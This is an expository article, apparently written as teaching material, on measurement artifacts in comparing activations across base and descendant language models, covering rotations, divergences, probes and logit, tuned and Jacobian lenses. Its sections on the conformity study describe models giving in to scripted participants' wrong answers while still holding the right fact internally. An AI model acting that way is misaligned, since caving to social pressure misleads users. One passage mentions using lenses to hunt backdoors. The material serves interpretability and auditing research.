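# Measurement artifacts in comparing internal representations across differently trained models

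## What it means to compare the insides of two models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In doing so, the network computes many intermediate lists of numbers, called activations. Developers save the network's weights at various points in training, and each saved set is called a checkpoint. To learn what a stretch of training did, such as the stretch that taught a model to refuse harmful requests, researchers can run the same text through the checkpoints from before and after it and compare the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, discusses such work under the name "model diffing".

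Activations come without labels, so every comparison uses a procedure that turns them into a number or a word. A measurement artifact is a difference, or lack of one, that comes from this procedure rather than from the models. Knowing what happens to a single token inside a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, helps explain how a procedure can produce artifacts.

### One token's way through a transformer

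To process the last token of the text "The capital of France is", the network first looks it up in a table, the embedding, and gets a vector of d numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, d is 4,096. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a running sum of that vector and everything the layers have added so far.

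Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions (here from "France", one would hope), and the MLP block, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Writing h for the stream after the previous layer, and leaving out the normalization at the entrance of each block:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both blocks read from the stream by multiplying it by one set of weights. They then apply a nonlinear operation to the result, multiply by another matrix, and add the output back to the stream.

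The model applies a final normalization after the last layer. RMSNorm, a common variant, replaces each coordinate x_i with g_i · x_i / √((x_1² + … + x_d²)/d), where g_i is a learned gain. The unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token, then turns the rescaled vector into a score z_v for each token v. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_w), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model predicts correctly, " Paris" gets the highest probability.

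In an ordinary run, only the final state of the residual stream goes through the unembedding. A researcher studying an intermediate layer has to supply a readout, which can be a similarity score, a trained classifier, or a lens that turns the layer's activation into a ranking of tokens.

### Descendants and independently trained models

A base model is a checkpoint trained only to predict text. Post-training then makes it follow instructions, converse and refuse harmful requests. Distillation, another common step, fine-tunes a base model on text from a stronger model. Both procedures start from the base model's weights, so the resulting models are its descendants. An independently trained model starts from its own random weights, even if it shares its architecture and training data with another model.

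The starting point matters because the numbering of a network's internal units is arbitrary. Reordering the hidden units in an MLP block, together with the weights leading into and out of them, leaves the block's function unchanged. Random initialization determines which unit ends up in which place, and nothing about later training favors reordering them. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used this to build a statistical test that pairs the hidden units of two models by similarity and checks whether units with the same number tend to match. Among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, all 69 related pairs showed the match. For Llama 2 and its descendant CodeLlama, the p-value was below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. The match held even for Llemma, a descendant trained on 750 billion more tokens. Llama 2 and the older, independently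 trained LLaMA-7B showed no significant match, with p-values of 0.60 from weights and 0.25 from activations. The units also did not match in two OLMo models that shared a recipe and a dataset and differed only in initialization and data order.

Some descendants keep their base model's coordinates much more closely than others. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared activations prompt by prompt using the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Checkpoints after reinforcement learning had cosines of 0.9998 or higher with their base models, while distilled models had cosines of 0.79 to 0.96. The size of the shift also matters for tools built on the original model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a tool trained to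 describe the original model's activations in words also works on lightly fine-tuned descendants, losing accuracy mainly where fine-tuning had shifted activations most.

Two models can still represent related content when their coordinates are unrelated. According to *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), feature dictionaries from the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 do not carry over to the 9-billion version without further training. But a learned linear map between the two residual streams does transfer some things, including directions that switch the language of the reply, though these work well for some languages and poorly for others.

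### Measuring how far apart two predictions are

Outputs are easier to compare than activations, because token 500 means the same thing in two models with the same vocabulary. Three quantities recur in this work. The entropy of a distribution P, H(P) = −Σ p log p, measures its uncertainty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q), is the average penalty for predicting with Q when outcomes follow P. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2. All three are in bits when the logarithms are base 2 and in nats when they are natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

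Suppose a base model gives "Yes" and "No" probability one half each, and its post-trained descendant gives "Yes" 0.99 and "No" 0.01. Call the distributions P and Q. Then:

| Quantity | Value in bits |
|---|---|
| H(P) | 1.00 |
| H(Q) | 0.08 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 2.33 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.92 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.28 |

The two KL values differ because KL(P‖Q) is large when Q gives little probability to an outcome that is common under P. Here, Q gives 1 percent to "No", which P produces half the time. If Q gave "No" zero probability, KL(P‖Q) would be infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds 1 bit. Researchers compare whole models by averaging such a divergence over many inputs.

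A small divergence between two models' outputs is weak evidence about their internals. CodeLlama was trained from Llama 2, yet Zhu and colleagues found that its predictions differ more from Llama 2's than LLaMA-7B's do (log Jensen–Shannon divergence of −10.62 against −11.10).

### Rotating a network without changing it

A small example shows the reverse case, in which outputs agree exactly but activations look unrelated. Ignoring normalization, suppose a model has a two-dimensional stream and a vocabulary of two tokens. Its last state is h = (2, 1) and its unembedding U is the identity matrix, so the scores are 2 and 1 and the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. A second model rotates the space by 90 degrees with the matrix Q, whose rows are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so its last state is hQ = (−1, 2). Its unembedding is QᵀU, which undoes the rotation, so the scores are hQQᵀU = hU = (2, 1), as before.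 But the dot product of the two states is zero, so their cosine is also zero. The same holds for every other vector in the plane, so a researcher who compared the two models activation by activation would find a cosine of zero on every input.

The construction extends to a full transformer. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that for any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection, so that QQᵀ is the identity) the following changes leave the output as it was:

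- the embedding E becomes EQ
- every matrix W_in that reads from the stream becomes QᵀW_in
- every matrix W_out that writes to it becomes W_outQ
- the unembedding U becomes QᵀU

The proof starts by rotating the first state. Each reading matrix undoes the rotation before the nonlinear step, and each writing matrix reapplies it, so each block's output matches the rotated stream it is added to. RMSNorm's division step is compatible with this because it divides a vector by a multiple of its length, which rotation preserves. The learned gains would break the argument because they stretch each coordinate differently, so one first multiplies them into the weights that follow. LayerNorm, an older variant, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and a network with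 LayerNorm must be rewritten into RMSNorm form before the argument applies.

After a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the cosines between matching activations are typically within a few hundredths of zero. If Q = −I, which flips every sign, every cosine is exactly −1.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, randomly rotated a real model with 200 million parameters. The loss, about 3.02 nats, changed by much less than it varies between training runs with different seeds. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, rotated Llama 2 models to make them easier to compress. In the tenth layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, a few coordinates had huge values before the rotation and none did afterwards. Someone counting extreme coordinates would find a large difference between the two networks, even though they compute the same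 function.

In trained models, however, the coordinates of the stream do not seem to be arbitrary. If they were, extreme values should spread over many coordinates, but the 200-million-parameter model had only 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attribute this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. The rotated network is still a valid counterexample because the architecture treats all directions alike, but ordinary training would be unlikely to produce it.

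Two models can produce the same outputs even if their last hidden states differ by an invertible linear map that is not a rotation, as long as the unembedding compensates. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theorem that if two models have identical output distributions, and the states and the unembedding vectors span the whole space, then their last hidden states can differ only by an invertible linear map. This guarantee does not extend, even approximately, to models with nearly identical outputs. The paper constructs pairs of models whose KL divergence shrinks towards zero while no linear map brings their last hidden states together. It does this by shuffling which tokens sit next to each other in the space and then making both models ever more confident. Once the top token has almost all the probability,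 the arrangement of the other tokens has little effect on the divergence.

A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, does derive a guarantee from KL divergence when every token has probability at least τ, but it multiplies the divergence by 4(ln τ)²/τ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. In practice, we can infer very little about two models' internal geometry from a small KL divergence between them.

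### What a claim of difference has to fix

The two models in the rotated pair have different activations but compute the same thing. A claim comparing the insides of two models is therefore incomplete until it states which differences in activations it ignores. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual candidates: reordering the coordinates, rotating or reflecting them, scaling them all by one factor, shifting them by a constant vector, applying any invertible linear map, or combining such a map with a shift. Similarity measures differ in which of these they ignore.

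A measure that ignores too many kinds of difference can make different models look identical. Suppose it ignores every invertible linear map and there are fewer inputs than dimensions, say 500 prompts in a space of 4,096. Any two models then score as identical if each model's activation vectors are linearly independent. A measure that ignores only rotations can have the opposite problem and report a difference when both models encode the same information. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, take four artificial neurons that encode an angle and shift all their preferred angles together. A readout adjusted to the shift still recovers the angle perfectly, yet the dot product between the responses to two neighbouring test angles varies between 0 and 0.5, which no rotation of the activations could cause. The choice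 of what to ignore therefore has to depend on the question. A rotation matters to an analyst who wants to reuse an old classifier unchanged, but not to one who asks only whether the information survives.

A comparison must also fix the input, token position, layer and readout, which are easier to get wrong. Both models must receive the same tokens, so a chat template can't be applied to only one of them. For this reason, Tsatsos fed raw text to both base and descendant models, although this meant running the chat models outside their normal format. The position matters because each token has its own stream. That study averages over the last eight tokens of a prompt, so its results concern the end of the prompt. The layer needs care because one widely used software library returns raw activations for every layer of Llama and Qwen2 models except the last, which has already gone through the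 final normalization. The claim should also specify the readout, since a cosine, a classifier and a lens respond to different parts of the same vector.

### Differences created and differences hidden

A measurement artifact can make two models seem to differ when they compute the same thing. Suppose a team trains a model twice with the same recipe but different random seeds, compares the two models' activations on the same sentences, finds cosines near zero and concludes that the two runs learned different things. Near-zero cosines don't support that conclusion, because a network and a rotated copy of it can also have them while computing the same thing. A fairer test would fit the best rotation between the two models' activations on some sentences, then compare the aligned activations on others.

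An artifact can also hide a difference between models. A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation x by w·x + b, with weights w and offset b learned from labelled prompts. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to a distilled and an instruction-tuned descendant of each. In the descendants, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes were still about as good at separating the two classes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts with alarming words in both. Their AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 from values around 0.9. An auditor who saw only the AUC might wrongly report that later training had not changed the representation of harm. A probe can miss such a change because its score depends only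 on the part of x that lies along w, so movement at right angles to w does not affect it.

An auditor who measured only the angle could make the opposite mistake and discard a probe that still works. If the turn were the only cause of loss, and the two classes formed round clouds of equal size, the probes on the distilled models should have kept 82 to 86 percent of the available separation between safe and unsafe prompts. They kept 88 to 98 percent, which is consistent with part of the turn being at right angles to w, but this finding is tentative because it comes from four model families. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and they turned by comparable amounts under distillation. An angle of 30 to 35 degrees therefore does not show that distillation affected safety in particular.

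## How the choice of lens changes the comparison

A linear probe can only detect a property that somebody has labelled beforehand. A lens needs no labels and ranks the whole vocabulary, so an analyst can notice words that nobody thought to test for. Three lenses are in common use, and they share one formula. If h is the residual stream at some layer, written as a column, norm is the final normalization and U is the unembedding, each lens computes

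softmax(Uᵀ norm(A h + b))

The lenses differ in the matrix A and the vector b, which can vary from layer to layer:

| Lens | A | b | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | identity | zero | What would the model predict if it stopped at this layer? |
| Tuned lens | trained | trained | How much of the final prediction can such a map recover from this layer? |
| Jacobian lens | averaged Jacobian | zero | Which words does this activation tend to make more likely, now or later? |

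A difference between two models can appear under one lens but not another. Where A and b come from helps explain why.

### The logit lens

If F_k is the update from layer k, the state at the end of a network with L layers is

h_final = h_ℓ + F_(ℓ+1) + F_(ℓ+2) + … + F_L

The logit lens sets every update after layer ℓ to zero and applies the final normalization and unembedding to h_ℓ. It needs no fitting. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 and found that GPT-2's decoded predictions converged fairly steadily to its final prediction.

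The logit lens treats the later layers as adding nothing, which is a poor guess if they add something large on every input. Suppose, ignoring normalization, that a model has two tokens, an identity unembedding and a state of (2, 0) at the layer of interest, and that a later layer always adds (0, 3). The final scores are 2 and 3, so the model predicts the second token, but the logit lens gives 2 and 0 and ranks the first token higher. If a second model adds the same constant before the layer of interest, its final scores are identical, but the logit lens gives 2 and 3. An analyst would conclude that the second model reaches its prediction earlier, even though the models differ only in where they add the constant.

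*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured this kind of bias as the KL divergence between the lens's token probabilities and the model's final next-token distribution, each averaged over many positions. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differ by 0.0068 bits. At more than half of the layers in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often just the input token.

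These models date from 2021 and 2022, but the problem affects comparisons generally. On an example text, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo before layer 21, while a better-fitted lens gave plausible predictions earlier. Someone who compared GPT-Neo with GPT-2 using only the logit lens might report that GPT-2 builds up its predictions gradually and GPT-Neo produces them abruptly near the end, but much of that difference would come from the lens.

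### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues repaired the logit lens in two steps. A learned constant b stands in for whatever the later layers add on every input. A learned matrix A corrects for a slower drift, since the directions in which activations vary change with depth (a few outlier dimensions make this worse). Training adjusts A and b at each layer to minimize the average of

KL(endpoint ‖ lens output)

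while the model's own weights stay fixed. A starts as the identity, and training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The target is the model's prediction and not the true next token, so the lens gains nothing from learning facts that the model lacks. The resulting lens is much less biased than the logit lens and closer to the endpoint.

The tuned lens's weakness is that its training rewards anything that helps to guess the model's final output, including mere correlates of it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, gives a prompt whose answer is "red" and which requires the model to identify the planet Mars first. The tuned lens already ranked "red" first from 38 percent of the way through the network, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars",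 then "red".

They also found that the tuned lens's trained matrix was close to the identity in early layers. Without the constant b, the lens's output there almost matched the logit lens's, so its early advantage came from b, which is the same for every input. Post-training changes which tokens a model usually produces, so two checkpoints with separately trained lenses would probably get different values of b, and their early layers could seem to differ even on identical activations.

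Belrose and colleagues anticipated the worry that their lens picks up features the model doesn't use. They found the directions that most affected the lens's output at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, erased each one from the model's activations, and measured how far the model's own predictions moved. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the tuned lens relies on directions the model uses. It doesn't show that the lens keeps the steps of a computation in order, because a direction can matter to the model and also make the final answer easy to guess.

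### The Jacobian lens

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final state per small unit of change in coordinate j at layer ℓ. Attention carries information forward, so a change at position t can affect the final state at t and at every later position t′. Gurnee and colleagues average these effects over positions and over a thousand prompts:

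J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

The lens then uses J_ℓ as its matrix A. If the later layers added nothing, J_ℓ would be the identity and the result would be the logit lens.

The Jacobian lens approximates the later layers as linear and replaces many different Jacobians with their average. If a direction raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average effect is zero. The lens then shows no effect, even though the direction changes the word's score in every context.

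In exchange, the Jacobian lens is better at finding intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model must compute a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the logit lens and tuned lens on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On the multi-step questions, erasing the concept's Jacobian-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as erasing its logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. But the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the network, and it can identify only concepts with single-token names, so "photosynthesis" shows up as "phot".

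The three lenses are different instruments, rather than better and worse versions of the same one. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that the logit-lens and Jacobian-lens directions for the same word are almost uncorrelated through the middle of the model. In one experiment, the researchers pushed the activation at the last token towards the name of another country's capital. Pushing along the logit-lens direction made the model give that capital on at least 90 percent of 79 items from layer 7 onwards. The Jacobian-lens direction reached that rate only from layer 28. The paper's explanation is that a logit-lens direction added at the last token travels along the residual stream to the output almost unchanged, so the model simply produces the word.

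### A lens that suits one model better

A conformity experiment shows how much the choice can matter between models. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, asked models questions such as which city is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Answering requires an unstated fact, here that the country is Spain. Scripted participants then insisted on a wrong answer. For the cases where the model gave in, the researchers checked how often the unstated fact was still among the lens's top 100 tokens, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated control:

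| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma look similar under the logit lens, but Qwen3.5-4B retains the fact three and a half times as often as Gemma under the Jacobian lens.

The second result depends on the cut-off, so it isn't simply the correct one. When Ni and Zou counted the top 500 tokens, the Jacobian-lens scores became 0.70 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.56 for Gemma, so the gap between the models fell from 0.61 to 0.14. In Gemma, with no cut-off, the logit lens ranked the fact above the control slightly more clearly than the Jacobian lens did. The fact had been present all along, but mostly outside the top 100 tokens. Ni and Zou also chose a separate range of layers for each model, which is reasonable but adds another way for the scores to differ.

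A comparison across models should at least report results at several cut-offs and subtract the result for a control word, since some tokens rank high whatever the input. Repeating the analysis with another lens is a further check.

### One lens for both checkpoints, or one each

When one model descends from the other, an analyst can fit a lens on the base model and use it for both, or fit a new lens on the descendant, but either choice can distort the comparison.

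Through a shared lens, a change of coordinates can look like lost content. In the extreme case, the rotated pair from the previous section, the original model's last state was (2, 1) and the rotated copy's was (−1, 2). If an analyst decodes both with the original's unembedding, the first token gets a probability of 0.73 in the original and 0.05 in the copy, although both models give it 0.73. Descendants usually stay much closer to their base, but the 17 to 35 degree turns that Tsatsos measured are large enough to worry about.

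Refitting the lens for each model can hide a real change in a layer. Suppose a layer of the base model supports the word "unsafe" with strength 3, and the later layers pass this on unchanged. In the descendant, the same layer supports the word with strength 1, and the later layers triple it. A lens fitted to the descendant includes the tripling, so it gives 3, the same value as the base model's lens.

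The output head (the final normalization and unembedding) also belongs to one model or the other. Sharing a lens may mean sharing only A and b, or sharing the head as well.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether two models can share a tuned lens's maps while each keeps its own unembedding. They trained a lens on Meta's LLaMA-13B and copied its maps to Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. They then compared the copied lens with one trained directly on Vicuna. On web text, the copied lens's predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than those of the directly trained lens. On dialogues, the two lenses did not differ significantly.

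From this they concluded that fine-tuning has a minimal effect on the representations the tuned lens uses. That conclusion seems somewhat too strong. A token of English text covers roughly four bytes, so 0.3 bits per byte is more than 1 bit per token. The test also measures only agreement with the endpoint, averaged over all kinds of text, so a change in how Vicuna represents a few words about harm would hardly show up.

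The Jacobian lens is a less reassuring example. Ni and Zou used two lenses for the instruction-tuned Gemma model, a public one fitted on the base model and their own, fitted on the tuned model. On the same activations, the score for the retained fact was 0.105 with the base lens and 0.237 with the refitted lens. Part of this gap might come from the text used for fitting rather than the change of model. But when they refitted Qwen3.5-4B's lens on dialogue, on mixed text and on Wikipedia articles, the scores moved by about 0.02 or less, and a refit for Llama-3.1-8B changed them by 0.01 to 0.05. Fitting text alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the doubling, though results from two other models aren't enough to be sure.

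### The output head can decide the result

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) isolated the effect of the head. It followed the open model Olmo-3-7B through three stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers), and reinforcement learning. Dalton applied a Jacobian lens fitted on the base model with 616 short texts to each checkpoint without refitting it.

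The test material was written addition, such as "8 + 1 (carry) = 9". Dalton fed each checkpoint the same text and decoded layer 23 just before the carried digit and just before the result. There were 30 examples of each. The table gives the median rank of the token that actually comes next, where 1 is best:

| Position and output head | SFT | DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the carried digit, checkpoint's own head | 1,136 | 33,643 | 49,591 |
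| Before the carried digit, base model's head | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Before the result, checkpoint's own head | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Before the result, base model's head | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows use the same activations and the same Jacobian. Olmo 3 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so a rank of 49,591 is about what a random ordering would give. The second row shows that this layer still contains information about the carried digit, and that a Jacobian from the base model can fit badly with a head from a later checkpoint. An analyst with only the first row would wrongly report that post-training progressively erased the digit.

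The mismatch also depends on position. The two heads nearly agree before the result, so an analyst who checked the lens only there would have found no problem. Dalton compares checkpoints using the base head, because it matches the model on which the lens was fitted and stays constant, but treats its output as an approximate description. The 30 examples came from steps that mattered most to the models' later reasoning, so the medians don't describe arithmetic text in general.

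Other researchers have made different choices. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) uses lenses to look for hidden backdoors. It decodes everything with the base model's lens and head so that the head can't cause differences between its methods. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) fits one Jacobian lens per base model but combines it with each fine-tuned model's own unembedding. The advantage is that the lens gives exactly the model's own output at the last layer, but given Dalton's result, it would be wise to check the earlier layers with the base head too.

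### Crossing two models with two lenses

Since each choice of lens has its own error, the natural control is to use both lenses. An analyst fits one lens on the base model and another on the descendant, then applies each lens to both models' activations, which gives four scores. The scores below are invented and represent the share of harmful prompts on which "dangerous" reaches a lens's top 10 at some middle layer.

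| Invented case | Base activations, base lens | Base activations, descendant's lens | Descendant's activations, base lens | Descendant's activations, own lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of coordinates | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Lost content | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Compensation by later layers | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With the base lens alone, all three cases show the same fall from 0.60 to 0.30. An analyst who gives each model its own lens would see the loss in the second case but almost no change in the first and third.

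To separate the effects, write s(m, k) for the score of model m's activations under lens k, with B for the base model and D for the descendant. The difference under own lenses splits into two parts:

s(D, D) − s(B, B) = [s(D, B) − s(B, B)] + [s(D, D) − s(D, B)]

Only the activations change in the first bracket, and only the lens changes in the second. The brackets sum to −0.30 + 0.28 = −0.02 for the change of coordinates, −0.30 − 0.01 = −0.31 for lost content, and −0.30 + 0.30 = 0 for compensation.

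The first and third cases still look nearly alike because the sum leaves out the score of the base activations under the descendant's lens. That score is 0.40 in the first case, where coordinates have changed and each lens works worse on the other model's activations. It is 0.85 in the third, where later layers compensate. There, the descendant's lens gives higher scores for both models, and the base activations score higher than the descendant's under either lens.

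The published tests of transfer cover only half of this table. Belrose and colleagues applied two lenses to Vicuna's activations, and Ni and Zou applied two to those of the tuned Gemma, but neither comparison includes the base model's activations under the descendant's lens. Gemma's rise from 0.105 to 0.237 could therefore reflect changed coordinates, stronger amplification by later layers, or both.

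Real data will be less tidy than the invented cases. A top-10 threshold can exaggerate a small shift in rank, so the average logarithm of the rank is a useful second score. Fitting each lens twice on different texts shows how much the scores change from refitting alone. If the heads differ, crossing them as well gives eight scores instead of four. If both lenses miss a concept, all the scores will be low, and the design won't show that the lenses missed it.

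Gurnee and colleagues compared base and post-trained models by giving both a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and whose pain had gone. While the post-trained model was still processing the user's sentence, the Jacobian lens gave "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". For the base model it gave "pain", "now" and "feels". The paper describes "applying the J-lens identically to both", which could mean using the same matrix for both models or fitting a separate matrix to each with the same method. These are different comparisons.

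Some of the evidence doesn't depend on this. With a normal dose of 1,000 mg, the post-trained model's words changed to "safely", "safe" and "maximum", so its activations clearly distinguish the two doses. In nine related prompts about bereavement, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked at the top for both models during the reply, which shows that the lens can detect such words in the base model. It could still be worse at detecting them in the middle of a user's message, since Dalton's arithmetic shows that a lens can work at one position and fail a few tokens earlier.

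### What goes into fitting a Jacobian lens

The amount of fitting text seems to matter fairly little. Gurnee and colleagues fitted the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with anywhere from one to a thousand prompts. With ten prompts, it already found intermediate concepts better than the other two lenses, and more text improved it modestly. Restricting the kind of text or leaving out certain positions did not meaningfully improve it.

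Newer versions of the lens may be more sensitive. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe one, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey. It sorts activations into eight clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians with weights fitted on test questions that the model answers correctly. If someone fits this lens separately to two checkpoints, and one checkpoint answers more of the questions correctly, the two lenses will be fitted to different data. Using only the questions that both checkpoints answer correctly would avoid this.

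The target layer, where the Jacobian ends, can greatly affect what a lens shows. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes added noise. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) found a much larger effect in models that run the same layers repeatedly. One such model, Ouro-2.6B, passes text through its 48 layers four times. A lens aimed at the end of the fourth pass gave only punctuation during the first three passes. Aiming a lens at the end of each pass instead produced meaningful words from the second pass onwards.

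The lens failed because Jacobians from different prompts agree less over longer distances, so they cancel when averaged. On a scale where the identity matrix has size 1, the averaged Jacobian in Ouro had size 1.24 one layer from its target, but only 0.13 to 0.3 at distances of more than one pass. Size alone doesn't determine whether a lens works, though. In the ordinary transformer Qwen3.6-27B, a Jacobian spanning 39 layers still carried the unstated concept "Italy" to its target. A Jacobian from Ouro's second pass to its third lost the concept, even though its overall statistics were better.

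Wang and Reid therefore compare readouts only at equal distances from their targets. They also warn that unevenly spaced targets can create trends across depth that aren't in the model. A base model and its descendant have the same layers, so using the same layer and target for both keeps the distances equal. No solution is perfect for models of different depth, because layers at the same relative depth, say halfway, lie at different distances from the end.

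### Objections to the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens predicts the model's next token badly. Gurnee and colleagues report that, through most of the network, its output is further from the final prediction than even the logit lens's. They argue that this is an advantage, because the directions that best anticipate the output aren't the ones that best expose the computation behind it. The experiments with known intermediate concepts support this argument, but the lens is still a poor choice for measuring how close a layer is to the final prediction.

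The words in a readout are also easy to overinterpret. In one of Dalton's examples, the text was "6 + 8 + 1 = 15". Just before the result, the lens gave "14" a higher probability than "15" in all four checkpoints. The number 14 is the subtotal without the carry, so the readout makes sense, but the next token was 15. Results also depend on how the words are counted. Wang and Reid obtained two results by looking at the top eight tokens, and neither held when they instead broke each activation down into a small set of lens directions.

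The noise in early layers is harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't tell whether those layers contain little that the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails because the layers are so far from its target. The same doubt applies to comparisons. If meaningful words appear at an earlier layer after post-training, the model may be forming the concepts sooner, or its later layers may have become easier to approximate with a single matrix.

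Interventions can test whether a readout reflects something the model uses. Ni and Zou took cases where a model had given in to the wrong answer and pushed its activations towards the unstated fact. In Qwen3.6-27B, this restored the original answer in 19 percent of cases at the best strength, against 9 percent for an unrelated control. In Gemma, it did so in at most 4 percent, the same as the control. Yet the two models had nearly equal Jacobian-lens scores, 0.22 and 0.24. The push may have missed the place where Gemma uses the fact, and the margin over the control in Qwen3.6-27B is uncertain, so this doesn't prove that the models differ. But equal lens scores don't establish that two models use a concept in the same way.

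## Normalization, scale and a few dominant dimensions

All three lenses pass an activation through the final normalization before decoding it. Normalization divides the vector by one number that depends on every coordinate, so if fine-tuning enlarges one coordinate, all the others come out smaller. Many similarity scores skip this step, but then the largest coordinates can dominate the result.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

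For a vector h with d coordinates, LayerNorm adds two steps to RMSNorm, subtracting the mean μ and adding a learned offset β_i:

LayerNorm: y_i = g_i · (h_i − μ)/σ + β_i, with μ = (1/d) Σ h_j and σ = √((1/d) Σ (h_j − μ)² + ε)

RMSNorm: y_i = g_i · h_i / r, with r = √((1/d) Σ h_j² + ε)

The g_i are the learned gains from before, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Apart from ε, multiplying h by a positive number doesn't change the output, because the numerator and denominator scale by the same factor. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) show in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* that the loss therefore doesn't depend on the length of the last state, so its gradient never directly pushes that length up or down. Two checkpoints can therefore have last states of very different lengths and still make identical predictions.

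The length of a residual stream vector matters at earlier layers. Each block takes a normalized copy of the stream as input, so its output doesn't grow with the stream, and the same update changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. If one model's vectors are uniformly longer than another's, the difference cancels in cosine similarity but still affects Euclidean distance and the training of a crosscoder, a dictionary of features learned jointly from both models.

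### Choices before the comparison

An analyst has to decide whether to compare activations before or after normalization. Raw activations keep their length and extreme coordinates. Normalized activations are what the next block receives, but they include that block's learned gains, which can differ between checkpoints.

Analysts often fold the gains into the next matrix, as in the proof about rotated networks. With row vectors, the unembedding U becomes DU, where D is the diagonal matrix of gains, and the gains are set to 1. This changes the normalized activations but not the scores. Suppose h/r is (1, 1) and the gains are 1 and 3. The normalization outputs (1, 3) before folding and (1, 1) afterwards, and the cosine between these vectors is 0.89. An analyst who folds the gains in only one of two identical checkpoints could therefore report that they differ.

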